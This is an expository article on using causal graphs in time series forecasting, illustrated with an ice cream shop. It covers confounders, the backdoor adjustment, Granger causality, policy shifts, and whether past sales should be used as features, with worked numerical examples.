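# Causal graphs in time series forecasting: choosing features, dropping past values and the problem of unobserved confounders

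## Forecasts, interventions and causal graphs

Time series forecasting estimates the next values in a series of regular measurements, such as a shop's daily sales or the number of deaths in a city each day. Forecasters can use the series' own past values and outside influences such as prices, weather and holidays. To choose among these inputs, some forecasters draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from price to sales means that price directly influences sales. Causal graphs come from the study of interventions, or what happens when someone acts on a system, and their use in forecasting has raised doubts about the standard practice of predicting future values from past ones. Yesterday's sales usually resemble today's, but this may be only because the same promotion or hot spell raised both. Forecasters disagree about whether a model should use yesterday's sales in that case, and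 the question is harder when the shared cause is missing from the data.

The example here is a shop that sells ice cream by the tub. The target, Y(t), is the series to forecast, here the number of tubs sold on day t. (Sales fall short of demand on days when the freezer runs empty, so forecasters often correct for this first.) A driver, X(t), is a variable outside the sales series that may influence it, such as the price, a promotion or the temperature. Textbooks have many other names for drivers. *Causal models and predictors*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, lists predictors, indicators and exogenous variables among them. A feature is any input to a forecasting model, whether it comes from a driver or from the target's own past.

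A lag is a distance back in time. Sales at lag 1 are yesterday's, Y(t−1), and sales at lag 7 are those of the same weekday last week. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own lagged values, so sales at a shop that is busy every Saturday and quiet every Tuesday have a strong autocorrelation at lag 7. Autoregressive models forecast from this correlation alone. The simplest has the form Y(t) = a₀ + a₁Y(t−1) + error, with coefficients fitted to the sales history, and a forecaster can add Y(t−2) and older values in the same way. Machine learning models more often use lagged target features, which are inputs built from past values of the target. A common one is the exponentially weighted moving average, in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with each day back. With a smoothing parameter of 0.25, the most recent day has weight 1, the day before it 0.75 and the day before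 that 0.5625, and the average is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights.

The forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches, limits which features are usable. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (Wick, Kerzel and colleagues, 2020) points out that for a forecast three days ahead, the newest available sales figure is Y(t−3). Among the drivers of sales, the shop knows next week's prices because it sets them, but it has to forecast next week's temperature. A fair test of a weather-based sales forecast must therefore use the predicted weather, because the shop won't know the actual weather when it places the order.

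### Observing a price and setting a price

Suppose the shop has sold tubs at 5 on some days and at 6 on others. An employee who sees that Friday's price is 5 and wants to know how many tubs to order needs the expected sales given that price, E[Y | X = 5]. The average sales on past days with that price are an estimate of it. A manager who is deciding whether to charge 5 on Friday needs E[Y | do(X = 5)], the expected sales if the shop sets the price to 5 regardless of what would normally determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-notation. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their introduction to causal inference, that conditioning on a value changes nothing in the world and only selects a subset of cases, while intervening changes the system.

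The distinction is easy to miss because the word "control" is used for both. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, note that an experimenter who controls a variable sets its value, while an analyst of observational data who controls for it usually stratifies the data or adds the variable to a regression. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction for retail. Sales forecasting estimates how many units sell at the retailer's actual prices, while counterfactual prediction estimates how much sales would change if the retailer raised or cut a price by 10% and nothing else about the store or the week changed.

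A model can forecast well and still give no basis for predicting the effect of an intervention. In *Causal models and predictors*, a regression estimates monthly sales as 4,241.03 plus 48.77 times the advertising budget, and the correlation between sales and advertising is 0.87. The chapter recommends advertising as a predictor of sales but warns against using the coefficient of 48.77 to plan advertising spending. High sales may have led the company to increase its advertising budget, or the company may have stocked more of the product whenever it advertised.

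The simplest kind of intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, such as a price of 5 for a day. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) also defines interventions that follow a rule, such as "charge 5 whenever yesterday's sales fell below 80", and interventions that draw the value at random. All of them are assumed to affect the rest of the system only through the chosen variable. If a shop cuts its price and puts a banner in the window on the same day, it has made two interventions, and the rise in sales is their combined effect.

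### Causal graphs drawn out over time

In a causal graph for time series, each variable appears once for every day, so price today and price yesterday are separate points. The graph for the ice cream shop might contain the arrows X(t) → Y(t) for price, H(t) → X(t) and H(t) → Y(t) for holidays, and perhaps Y(t−1) → X(t), if the manager tends to cut the price after a slow day. *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial by Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) on inferring such graphs from data, distinguishes three ways of drawing them. A full graph covers the whole observation period and becomes unmanageable for all but very short series. A window graph shows only as many days as the longest lag requires, which is enough if the influences stay the same from day to day. A summary graph leaves out time, so price and sales can each point at the other. Such loops cannot occur in full and window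 graphs, because influence runs only forward in time.

An arrow represents a direct effect only relative to the variables in the graph. Price affects sales through customers' decisions, for example, which a more detailed graph would include. Much of the information in a graph is in its missing arrows. If there is no arrow from Y(t−1) to Y(t), yesterday's sales are assumed to have no direct effect on today's. Some methods for inferring graphs draw an arrow wherever the past of one series improves the prediction of another, a criterion that goes back to the economist Clive Granger. Eichler and Didelez regard a series that meets this criterion as only potentially causal. Here, an arrow from price to sales has the stronger meaning that changing the price would change sales.

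Any path through a graph, whichever way its arrows point, is built from three basic types of structure. They differ in what happens when an analyst holds the middle variable fixed by looking only at days when it has the same value.

In a common cause structure, X ← Z → Y, Z influences both X and Y. For example, holidays bring both discounts and customers, so low prices and high sales occur together even if customers ignore the price. Comparing holidays only with holidays, and ordinary days only with ordinary days, removes this part of the association.

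In a chain X → M → Y, X affects Y through the middle variable M. For example, a price cut today leads customers to fill their freezers, and full freezers reduce sales next week. Retailers call this pantry loading. An analyst who compares only weeks in which customers had equal stocks at home holds M fixed, which closes the path and hides a real effect. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the price cut did not reduce later sales.

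The rule is reversed for a common effect on a path, called a collider, as in A → C ← B. The two causes are unrelated until someone holds their effect fixed. Greenland and Pearl illustrate this with two independent variables that each equal 0 or 1 and a third that is their sum. Suppose the shop manager calls in one extra cashier for a promotion and one for a hot day, and promotions are as likely on hot days as on cool ones. Among days with exactly one extra cashier, all the promotion days are cool and all the others are hot. Promotion and heat are therefore perfectly negatively associated among these days, though they are independent across all days. Holding fixed a consequence of the common effect, such as the day's wage bill, can create the same kind of association.

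### The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

These structures determine when data from ordinary trading can answer a question about setting the price. A backdoor path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, like the path from price back to the holiday and on to sales. It carries association that is not an effect of price. As Pearl, Glymour and Jewell define it, a set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for X and Y if

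- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, that is, something X influences directly or through other variables, and
- Z blocks all the backdoor paths from X to Y.

A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. A set that meets the criterion is an adjustment set. The criterion excludes descendants of the variable being intervened on because adjusting for them can block part of the effect itself, as in the case of the full freezers.

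The full set of X's direct causes always satisfies the criterion, but an analyst may not have data on all of them and may not need it. Suppose the manager sets discounts using a private list of local events, and these events raise sales only by bringing more people into the street. The path is price ← events → footfall → sales. If price has no influence on how many people walk past, adjusting for a count of passers-by blocks this path, and the analyst doesn't need the list of events.

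Given an adjustment set, the effect of setting the price follows from the adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The derivation starts by removing the arrow from holiday to price, because holidays no longer influence the price if the shop sets it itself. The share of each type of day (holiday or not), P(Z = z), and the expected sales for each combination of price and type of day stay the same. Price and holiday are independent in the altered graph, so each type of day is weighted by its overall share. An ordinary conditional expectation averages the same expected sales but weights them by P(Z = z | X = x), the share of each type of day among days with that price.

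The following invented records of 100 days show how far apart the two can be. The shop usually discounts on holidays and rarely otherwise.

| Type of day | Days at price 5 | Average sales at 5 | Days at price 6 | Average sales at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday (20 days) | 16 | 200 | 4 | 180 |
| Ordinary (80 days) | 4 | 120 | 76 | 100 |

On either type of day the lower price sells 20 more tubs. Of the 20 days with a price of 5, however, 16 were holidays, so

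E[Y | X = 5] = 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 120 = 184,

while for a price of 6 the same calculation gives 0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 100 = 104. Read as an effect, the difference of 80 tubs would make the discount look four times as powerful as it is. The adjustment formula weights holidays by their share of all days, which is 0.2:

E[Y | do(X = 5)] = 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 120 = 136
E[Y | do(X = 6)] = 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 100 = 116

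The difference is 20. Both 184 and 136 are correct answers. The best estimate is 184 if a forecaster knows only that the day's price is 5 and the shop keeps its pricing habits. If the shop moved to a price of 5 every day and kept ordering 184 tubs, it would order 48 too many a day on average. Such a change in how a driver is set is called a policy shift. In this example, the two estimates agree if the forecaster also knows whether the day is a holiday, since E[Y | X = 5, holiday] is 200 whether the shop observed the price or chose it.

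If the shop had tossed a coin each morning to choose the price, no arrow would enter X(t) and the plain averages would give the effect. This is why randomised experiments need no adjustment to remove confounding. Without randomisation, the calculation depends on having data in every cell of the table and on the graph being right, which the sales figures alone cannot establish. The estimate of 136 depends heavily on the only four ordinary days that had a discount. If nobody had recorded the holidays, they would be an unobserved confounder, a common cause of price and sales that is missing from the data, and the analyst would have only the plain averages of 184 and 104.

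In a time series, the adjustment set can include past values. Eichler and Didelez prove a version of the criterion for time series that conditions on the history of a chosen group of series, including the target, up to the day of the intervention. Past sales can therefore help answer a causal question.

### A promotion that lasts two days

Let the shop put a stand by its entrance for two days, yesterday and today, and leave the price alone. The promotion, P, raises sales on both days:

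Y(t−1) ← P → Y(t)

Wick and colleagues call a variable in this position a temporal confounder, because it influences the series at several times. In slides on the same problem, Kerzel and Wick (2021) give price, advertising and weather as other examples. Suppose the stand is there in half of all such two-day periods, expected daily sales are 150 with it and 100 without it, and the remaining daily variation is independent with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the two days' sales is then about 0.86, but it is zero both among periods with the stand and among periods without it. If a coach party had bought 50 extra tubs yesterday, today's expected sales would not change.

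Y(t−1) may also influence Y(t) directly, alongside the shared cause. Customers who filled their freezers yesterday may stay away today. The graph would then have an arrow from Y(t−1) to Y(t) with a negative effect, and the autocorrelation in the shop's records would combine this effect with that of the shared cause.

Kerzel and Wick advise leaving past sales out of the features so that the model has to learn from the drivers, but the diagram alone does not settle whether to do so. The backdoor path between yesterday's sales and today's distorts any estimate of the effect of yesterday's sales on today's. The shop does not need that estimate to stock its freezer or set its price. If the model already has the promotion as a feature, yesterday's sales add nothing in this diagram, whereas if nobody recorded the promotion, they are the model's only information about it. If the manager cuts the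 price after slow days, the diagram gains a backdoor path for the effect of price, X(t) ← Y(t−1) ← P → Y(t), and holding yesterday's sales fixed closes it.

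## Theory: features for predicting and features for estimating effects

A feature improves a forecast if it carries information about the target that the other features lack. It improves an estimate of an effect if holding it fixed removes association that is not part of the effect. A causal graph gives a rule for choosing features for each purpose, and the two rules often lead to different choices.

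### Which features a forecast needs

The Markov blanket of a variable in a causal graph consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If a forecaster knows every variable in the target's blanket, no other variable in the graph adds information about the target. The other causes of the effects belong to the blanket because of colliders. On a day without deliveries, the ice cream shop's stock at closing time equals its opening stock minus the tubs sold. Opening stock may be unrelated to sales, and closing stock alone predicts them poorly, but together they give the day's sales exactly.

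In the morning, the shop does not know its closing stock. Anything today's sales influence happens later, so the direct effects drop out of the usable blanket, and there is no longer a reason to include the other causes of those effects. If the shop knows every direct cause of today's sales in advance, the blanket shrinks to those causes. A table compiled afterwards may still have closing stock in the same row as sales, and a model trained on it scores almost perfectly in a backtest but is useless in practice.

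A forecaster rarely knows the values of all the target's causes and has to replace the unknown ones with variables that predict them. For example, a sales forecast may use yesterday's temperature in place of today's. If nobody measures the temperature, yesterday's sales may be the best remaining sign of a hot spell. The best set of features therefore depends on the forecast horizon and on which variables were recorded, as well as on the graph, and it can include variables that do not influence the target.

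Estimating an effect, unlike forecasting, requires an adjustment set, and whether a variable belongs in that set does not depend on how well it predicts sales. Suppose heat raises sales strongly, but the manager ignores the weather when setting prices. An analyst can then estimate the effect of price on sales without including temperature, and the estimate will not be biased by the omission. Including temperature would only make the estimate more precise.

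### Six kinds of feature

The table lists six candidate features for a model of the shop's sales. The last column is about the effect of price, except in the row for cashiers, where it is about the effect of a promotion.

| Feature | Example | In a forecast | In an effect estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Holidays, which bring discounts and customers | Helps | Closes a backdoor path |
| Intermediate step | Ice cream in customers' freezers after last week's discount | Helps, if the shop can measure it | Hides part of the effect |
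| Common effect | Extra cashiers for promotions and hot days | Can help | Can create a false association |
| Consequence of the target | Closing stock | Arrives too late | Hides or distorts the effect |
| Instrument | The supplier's cost, which affects sales only through price | Can help if a confounder is unobserved | Increases bias from that confounder |
| Stand-in for a missing cause | A nearby kiosk's drink sales, for unrecorded local events | Helps | Often removes part of the bias |

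A confounder is the easy case because including it both improves the forecast and corrects the effect estimate, as with the holidays in the invented records of 100 days.

Whether a variable is an intermediate step depends on the effect being estimated. Yesterday's sales can be an intermediate step between yesterday's price and today's sales. If the manager cuts the price after slow days, yesterday's sales can also confound the effect of today's price on today's sales.

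The cashiers show how far apart the two aims can be. Suppose the shop sells 100 tubs on a cool day without a promotion, a promotion adds 20, and heat adds 30. Half of all days have a promotion and half are hot, independently of each other. Each of the two still brings in one extra cashier, whom the manager rosters a day ahead, and nobody records the temperature. A model that uses only the promotion forecasts 135 tubs with it and 115 without it. The difference of 20 is the true effect, but every forecast is wrong by 15 because the model lacks the temperature. With P = 1 for a promotion and C for the number of extra cashiers, a regression on both gives

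Y = 100 − 10P + 30C,

which fits every day exactly. The forecast error has fallen from 15 to zero, while the estimated effect of a promotion has gone from +20 to −10. The coefficient of −10 combines the gain of 20 from the promotion with the loss of 30 from the cooler weather that accompanies it among days with equal numbers of cashiers.

Controlling for a consequence of the target distorts effect estimates in a similar way. If an analyst compares only days with the same opening stock and the same closing stock, those days also have the same sales, so price will appear to have no effect.

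Instruments are less intuitive. Let the supplier's cost Z, unrecorded local events U and the manager's whims V be independent, each with variance 1, and let them determine price and sales as follows:

X = Z + U + V
Y = bX + dU + noise

The effect of price is b. A regression of sales on price alone gives b + d/3, because events account for a third of the variation in price. Adding the supplier's cost gives b + d/2. The bias grows because events account for half of the variation in price that remains when the cost is held fixed. The forecast improves for the same reason. Price now predicts the events better, so the error variance due to events falls from 2d²/3 to d²/2. An analyst can instead use the supplier's cost to recover b, by dividing its covariance with sales by its covariance with price.

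Adding a stand-in for U to the regression reduces the bias in this example. If the kiosk's drink sales equal U plus independent noise of variance 1, including them alongside price gives a price coefficient of b + d/5. The remaining bias would disappear only if the kiosk's sales measured the events perfectly. If the shop's price also influenced the kiosk's sales, adjusting for them could remove part of the price effect, so the choice would be different.

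### Granger causality

Forecasters often decide on a candidate series by trying it out, and keep it if its past values reduce the forecast error. Granger causality is a formal version of this test. Relative to a given collection of series, X does not Granger-cause Y if

P(Y(t) | past of all the series) = P(Y(t) | past of all the series except X).

The collection includes Y, so X has to add something to what Y's own past already provides. The definition does not refer to interventions. Granger wrote in 1969 that it was "based entirely on the predictability of some series". Carlson and Shephard (2026) quote this remark in *When are time series predictions causal?* when they describe the concept as being about prediction.

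An unobserved variable can produce a predictive gain without any influence. Suppose a harbour café sells more coffee on days when a cruise ship docks, and the passengers reach the ice cream shop a day later. With S for the ship, the graph is

Coffee(t−1) ← S(t−1) → Y(t).

If the shop has no record of the ships, the café's sales yesterday improve the shop's forecast of its own sales today. But giving away coffee at the harbour would not make the shop sell more tubs. Mogensen (2024), in *Deceivingly simple causal effect estimation from time series data*, uses a graph of the same form, in which one process drives two others and one of these can help to predict the other.

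Mogensen also gives a result more favourable to Granger's test. If the data include every relevant series and influences take at least one time step, then under regularity conditions one series Granger-causes another, given all the rest, exactly when the causal graph has an arrow from the first to the second. If some series are missing, the tests can still narrow the possible graphs to a class with the same predictive relations. Disputes over Granger causality in a particular application are therefore mostly about what is missing from the data.

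Hidden causes can also distort the coefficients of series that do have an effect. An example from Eichler and Didelez becomes easier to follow with names from the shop. Let A be its advertising, W the visits to its website and Z mentions in the local press, which nobody records. All are deviations from their averages, and Z and the noise terms are independent with equal variance:

W(t) = Z(t−1) + 0.5A(t−1) + noise
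Y(t) = Z(t−2) + 0.5W(t−1) + noise

Advertising may also respond to earlier visits. Without data on the press, the best linear forecast of sales is

Y(t) = 1.0W(t−1) − 0.25A(t−2).

The coefficient of visits is twice their effect on sales, because a day with many visits is also a sign of a press mention. Advertising has a negative coefficient, even though its only effect on sales is to raise them through visits. The forecast needs this coefficient to discount visits that came from advertising, since those aren't a sign of press coverage. Someone who read these coefficients as separate effects would cut the advertising budget.

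### Conditions for reading an effect from the graph

The same equation still gives the right total effect of advertising. One extra unit of advertising brings 0.5 extra visits, which add 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 to the forecast, and the direct term subtracts 0.25. The result, 0.25, equals the true effect, 0.5 × 0.5. Eichler and Didelez's conditions explain why the equation gives the right effect for advertising but not for visits.

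The theory begins with two assumptions about the intervention. First, the decision to intervene on a driver at time t must be unrelated to everything that happened earlier and to the other series at time t. Second, the decision may affect the future only through the history of the whole system up to t, which includes the driver's new value. The whole system has to contain all relevant series, measured or not, so an analyst must justify these assumptions from knowledge of the subject, not with a statistical test.

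Given the other conditions, the histories of the measured series identify the effect if they block every backdoor path from the driver that ends with an arrow into the target or into one of the target's direct or indirect causes. In the example, every backdoor path from advertising starts with the arrow from visits to advertising, so the shop can block them all with its history of visits. The path from visits through the press to sales stays open, so the coefficient of 1.0 is not the effect of a visit.

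If an unmeasured event influences both advertising and sales, however, adjusting for the past of the measured series leaves a backdoor path open. Eichler and Didelez's front-door criterion can still identify the effect of advertising on sales if advertising affects sales only through visits, no backdoor path between advertising and visits is open, and adjusting for advertising blocks every backdoor path between visits and sales. In their linear example, the effect is the coefficient of advertising in the equation for visits multiplied by the coefficient of visits in the equation for sales. The calculation omits the coefficient of advertising in the equation for sales because it reflects only confounding.

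### When the difference between two forecasts is an effect

A shop with a working sales model might simply enter a price of 5, then a price of 6, and take the difference between the forecasts as the effect of the discount. Carlson and Shephard work out when this is correct. They define the effect through potential outcomes, which here are the sales on day t+h that would follow each possible price on day t. The shop observes only the outcome for the price it charged. The difference

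E[Y(t+h) | history, features, X(t) = 5] − E[Y(t+h) | history, features, X(t) = 6]

equals the average effect in those circumstances if, among days with the same history and features, the price is independent of the potential outcomes. The features here are other variables that come before the price decision. Carlson and Shephard prove four versions of the result, and the following pricing rules each satisfy one of them.

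| How the shop chooses between 5 and 6 | What the forecasts must take into account |
|---|---|
| It tosses a fair coin | Only the price |
| It makes 5 more likely on holidays | Price and holiday |
| It makes 5 more likely after slow days | Price and past sales |
| It does both | Price, holiday and past sales |

The theorem fails if the manager also uses information that is missing from the data, such as a list of local events. All four rules include some randomness. If the manager instead always charged 5 after a slow day, the records would contain no slow day followed by a price of 6, so one of the two forecasts would be an extrapolation.

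For later days, the difference includes the effects of the shop's reactions. If today's discount reduces tomorrow's sales, the manager may cut the price again, and the sales from the second cut count towards the total effect of the first. The direct effect is the difference the first cut would make if it did not change later prices.

### Statistical and causal risk

These results concern the true conditional expectations, which a fitted model only approximates. An approximation can be good enough for forecasting but far too poor for predicting the effect of an intervention, even if no confounder is missing. *Causal Forecasting* (Vankadara, Faller and colleagues, 2021) shows this for vector autoregressive models, in which each series depends linearly on recent values of all the series. A model's statistical risk is its expected squared error when past values arise without intervention. Its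 causal risk is its expected squared error after someone replaces one past value with a random draw from that variable's usual distribution, independent of the values around it.

The two can diverge because of strong autocorrelation. If yesterday's value is almost always close to the value of the day before, a model can attribute today's value to either of them and forecast about equally well. Only an intervention that separates the two reveals the mistake. For one-step forecasts of a single series with variance 1, Vankadara and colleagues derive the ratio

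causal risk / statistical risk = (δᵀδ + σ²) / (δᵀΣδ + σ²),

where δ is the vector of errors in the fitted coefficients, Σ the autocorrelation matrix and σ² the variance of the noise. Take a series that follows Y(t) = 0.495Y(t−1) + 0.5Y(t−2) + noise, which has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.99. The simpler model Y(t) = 0.99Y(t−1) has a typical forecast error of 0.14 standard deviations, against 0.12 for the true equation. If someone sets yesterday's value at random, the error of the simpler model rises to 0.71, while that of the true equation stays at 0.12. In terms of squared error, the causal risk of the simpler model is about 26 times its statistical risk.

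Vankadara and colleagues also simulated 10,000 stationary autoregressive processes for each of several model orders and fitted each by least squares to 100 observations. The causal error was often several times the statistical error. For real data (electricity use, road traffic and the hourly series of the M4 forecasting competition), they did not know what an intervention would have done, so they trained pairs of neural networks with the same architecture and replaced the last value before the forecast with a random one, either from the same series or from another. If the two forecasts then differ, at least one is wrong. The difference could be much larger than on the original data, by an order of magnitude for WaveNet with values from other series, but it changed little for transformers. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because two networks can produce the same wrong forecast,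 and a value from another series may be implausible in its new place.

### Policy shifts and invariant prediction

An association that depends on how people set a driver can disappear when they set it differently. Suppose the shop's manager stops scheduling extra cashiers for promotions. The equation that includes cashiers, which fitted every past day exactly, now forecasts 30 tubs too few on every promotion day. Promotions still add 20 tubs and heat still adds 30, so a model based on these two causes would need no change.

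*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this stability in a method for finding causes. Given all its direct causes, the target has the same distribution under interventions on any variables except the target itself. This can fail for a set that omits a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one. The method takes data from several environments, such as shops with different pricing policies, and tests for every set of candidate variables whether its relation to the target is the same in every environment. It keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. If the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% probability that all the variables it keeps are direct causes.

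The method is conservative and may select no variables. If all the environments are alike, even the empty set passes the test, so no variable is common to all the sets that pass. In a time series the environments are often unknown, because policies change gradually or without a record. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) test for stability over time instead in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, assuming that the target depends linearly on its causes with constant coefficients and Gaussian noise. Their method requires the behaviour of the drivers to change during the period. Under further assumptions, the variables it selects are still causes of the target when there are hidden confounders, though possibly indirect ones.

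Invariance is an assumption about the world, and some policy shifts violate it. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the equations of economic models reflect decisions that people make on the basis of what they expect, so a new policy changes the equations themselves. He illustrates this with Milton Friedman's theory of consumption, in which households spend a fixed share k of their long-run income and do not react to temporary gains and losses. A regression of spending on current income then has the slope

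k × Var(long-run income) / [Var(long-run income) + Var(temporary income)].

If k is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.45. A permanent rise in income would increase spending by 0.9 of the rise, and a one-off payment would not increase it at all, so 0.45 is wrong for both policies. The ice cream shop has the same problem if customers have learned to wait for its Friday discount. Some of the extra Friday sales are purchases moved from other days, so a permanent discount would not produce them. Even a randomised test of one-day discounts would not give the effect of a permanent one. Carlson and Shephard rule out such changes in behaviour by assuming that the functions that determine the outcomes stay the same when the driver changes.

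Lucas did not deny that the economic models of his time forecast well. He pointed out that forecasters routinely adjusted an equation's intercept by the average of its recent errors, a form of residual correction. This keeps short-term forecasts accurate even as the underlying relations drift, so their accuracy is not evidence that the model can predict the effects of a new policy.

### Why a model without causes can forecast better

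The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that forecasters who expect change should not always rely on causal models. In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Hendry (2008) explains that causal information always gives the best forecasts if the model matches the process that generates the data. This holds even when the process changes, because the model by definition changes with it. If the model is wrong but the process is stable, causal variables still have the advantage. If the model is wrong and the process shifts, which Hendry considers the realistic case in economics, causal variables are not guaranteed to forecast better.

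In his example, national output depends on the exchange rate until a break and on a second variable R afterwards. A forecaster who doesn't know about the break regresses output on both causes over the whole period. If the break comes after 80 of 100 periods, the regression on average still gives the exchange rate about 64% of its old coefficient, and R only about 36% of its true one. Large movements in the exchange rate then distort the forecasts, even though they no longer affect output. The forecast "same as last period" uses neither cause, and it is right on average from the second period after the break. Its individual errors may still be large, and a forecaster who knew the date of the break could do better with R.

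The most damaging changes are shifts in the level of a series. If a competitor opens next door and takes 30 sales a day, a model based on price and holidays over-forecasts by 30 every day until someone revises it. A model that starts from yesterday's sales makes that error once. Residual correction, which adds yesterday's error to today's forecast, has a similar benefit. The new error is the difference between two successive errors of the original model, so a constant shift cancels out. If the daily errors are otherwise independent, the correction doubles the error variance on ordinary days. *On winning forecasting competitions in economics* (Clements and Hendry, 1999) accordingly finds that non-causal models outperform causal ones at short horizons when the test period includes the time just after a break.

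These forecasts are no guide to policy. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, compare one-step forecasts of British GDP for 2008 to 2012 and find that a method that adapts quickly to level shifts has a much smaller bias and mean squared error than a conventional one. They add that the method is known to be wrong as a description of the economy, so its success does not justify using it as an economic model, least of all for policy. Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, propose forecasting with the statistical method and using the econometric model to correct the forecast for the planned change in policy. If recent sales suggest 90 tubs for tomorrow at the current price of 6, and the shop decides to charge 5, it would add the price cut's estimated effect of 20 tubs and order 110.

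## Theory: what happens when past values of the target are left out

Demand forecasters use recent sales partly because these help a forecast recover after a shift in level. Wick and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping such lagged target features out of the main forecasting model, because drivers such as price affect sales on several days and so cause temporal confounding.

### The argument for using only drivers

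Suppose the ice cream shop trains a model on today's discount and a moving average of recent sales. If a discount lasts a week, the model receives the same information twice, once from the discount itself and once from the sales it has already raised. Wick and colleagues argue that the model may then rely on the moving average and learn the wrong effect for the discount, because the training algorithm uses only correlations. They concede that this does not at first seem to hurt accuracy, but they worry that it makes forecasts harder to explain and less reliable in new conditions, since autocorrelation combines many influences, which makes it less stable than the effect of a single cause.

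They also point to an error around sudden peaks. If a one-day promotion doubles sales, the moving average does not predict the increase. The next day the average is high, so the model forecasts a second peak that does not occur. The same objection applies to classical methods such as exponential smoothing and to neural networks that use past sales as a sequence.

Their remedy has two steps. A machine learning model first forecasts sales from drivers such as price, promotions and weather. It may also use the day of the week and the time of year, which stand for seasonal causes. A residual correction then adjusts the forecast:

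corrected forecast = driver-based forecast × (average of recent sales / average of recent driver-based forecasts)

Both averages are exponentially weighted. If recent sales averaged 90 tubs and the model's forecasts for the same days averaged 100, the next forecast shrinks by a tenth, and so does the estimated effect of a discount, from 20 extra tubs to 18.

Wick and colleagues warn that using only drivers is not enough for causal inference, because the drivers can confound one another, as holidays confound the effect of discounts. They also warn that the correction can make forecasts slightly worse if the model lacks a cause. Errors that persist from day to day may then come from the missing cause rather than from a real influence of past sales, and correcting for them can reopen the backdoor path through that cause. Kerzel and Wick therefore advise forecasters to check thoroughly whether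 they have included every variable with a causal meaning.

In a backtest on Walmart sales, the two-step procedure had slightly lower errors than a model with moving averages of sales. A backtest can't show whether temporal confounding caused the difference, but the argument is simple enough to check with algebra.

### Four small models of the shop

The four models below are linear, and the shop has unlimited data, so the regression coefficients follow exactly from the variances and covariances. All variables are deviations from their averages. The noise terms e and v are independent from day to day and have variance 1. Each persistent series has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between one day and the next. U is an unrecorded cause.

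| Model | Equations | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Y(t) = X(t) + v(t), with X persistent | Discounts (X) last for several days, and no other lasting influence affects sales |
| Unrecorded heat | Y(t) = X(t) + U(t) + v(t), with X and U persistent and independent | Hot spells also raise sales, but the manager ignores the weather |
| Unrecorded events | X(t) = U(t) + e(t), Y(t) = X(t) + U(t) + v(t), with U persistent | Local events raise sales, and the manager gives larger discounts during them |
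| Reacting price | X(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + e(t), Y(t) = −X(t) + 0.5Y(t−1) + v(t) | The manager raises the price (X) after busy days and cuts it after slow ones |

The true effect of X(t) on Y(t) is 1 in the three models with discounts and −1 in the model with a reacting price. A regression of sales on X(t) alone gives the coefficient Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). If the regression also includes yesterday's sales, written Y₋₁ for short, the coefficient of X(t) becomes

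[Var(Y) · Cov(X, Y) − Cov(X, Y₋₁) · Cov(Y, Y₋₁)] / [Var(X) · Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y₋₁)²].

With unrecorded heat, for example, sales have variance 3. Today's sales have a covariance of 1 with today's discount and 1.6 with yesterday's sales, and today's discount has a covariance of 0.8 with yesterday's sales. The coefficient of the discount is therefore (3 − 0.8 × 1.6)/(3 − 0.8²) = 0.73. The coefficient of yesterday's sales is 0.34, and the variance of the forecast error is 3 − 0.73 × 1 − 0.34 × 1.6 = 1.73. The same calculation for all four models gives the following results.

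| Model | Autocorrelation of sales | Effect without Y(t−1) | Error variance without Y(t−1) | Effect with Y(t−1) | Error variance with Y(t−1) | Weight of Y(t−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record (true effect 1) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unrecorded heat (true effect 1) | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.34 |
| Unrecorded events (true effect 1) | 0.53 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.17 |
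| Reacting price (true effect −1) | 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a complete record, including the same information twice does no harm. Conditioning on today's discount, X(t), blocks the path Y(t−1) ← X(t−1) → X(t) → Y(t), so the regression gives yesterday's sales, Y(t−1), no weight, even though sales are clearly autocorrelated. With limited data, the estimated weight would differ from zero by chance, and algorithms that shrink coefficients can still divide an effect between two correlated features.

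Unrecorded heat is the case that supports Wick and colleagues. Yesterday's sales are a sign of a hot spell, so including them improves the forecast, but the estimated effect of the discount drops from 1.00 to 0.73. The causal graph shows why. Yesterday's sales are a collider on the path

X(t) ← X(t−1) → Y(t−1) ← U(t−1) → U(t) → Y(t),

and holding them fixed opens it. Take two days that both follow a day with sales of 150 tubs. If the shop had a large discount before one of them and none before the other, the day with the discount was probably cooler. Discounts and weather both last, so today's discount becomes a sign of cool weather, and the regression subtracts some of the effect of the cool weather from the effect of the discount.

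The false second peak appears here too. If the shop gives a discount of one unit for a single day, sales rise by 1 that day and return to normal the next. The equation with yesterday's sales forecasts a rise of 0.73 on the first day and 0.34 on the second. Even so, its errors are smaller on average than those of the model that uses only the discount. If the shop only needs to order stock and its pricing habits stay the same, it is better off keeping yesterday's sales in the equation.

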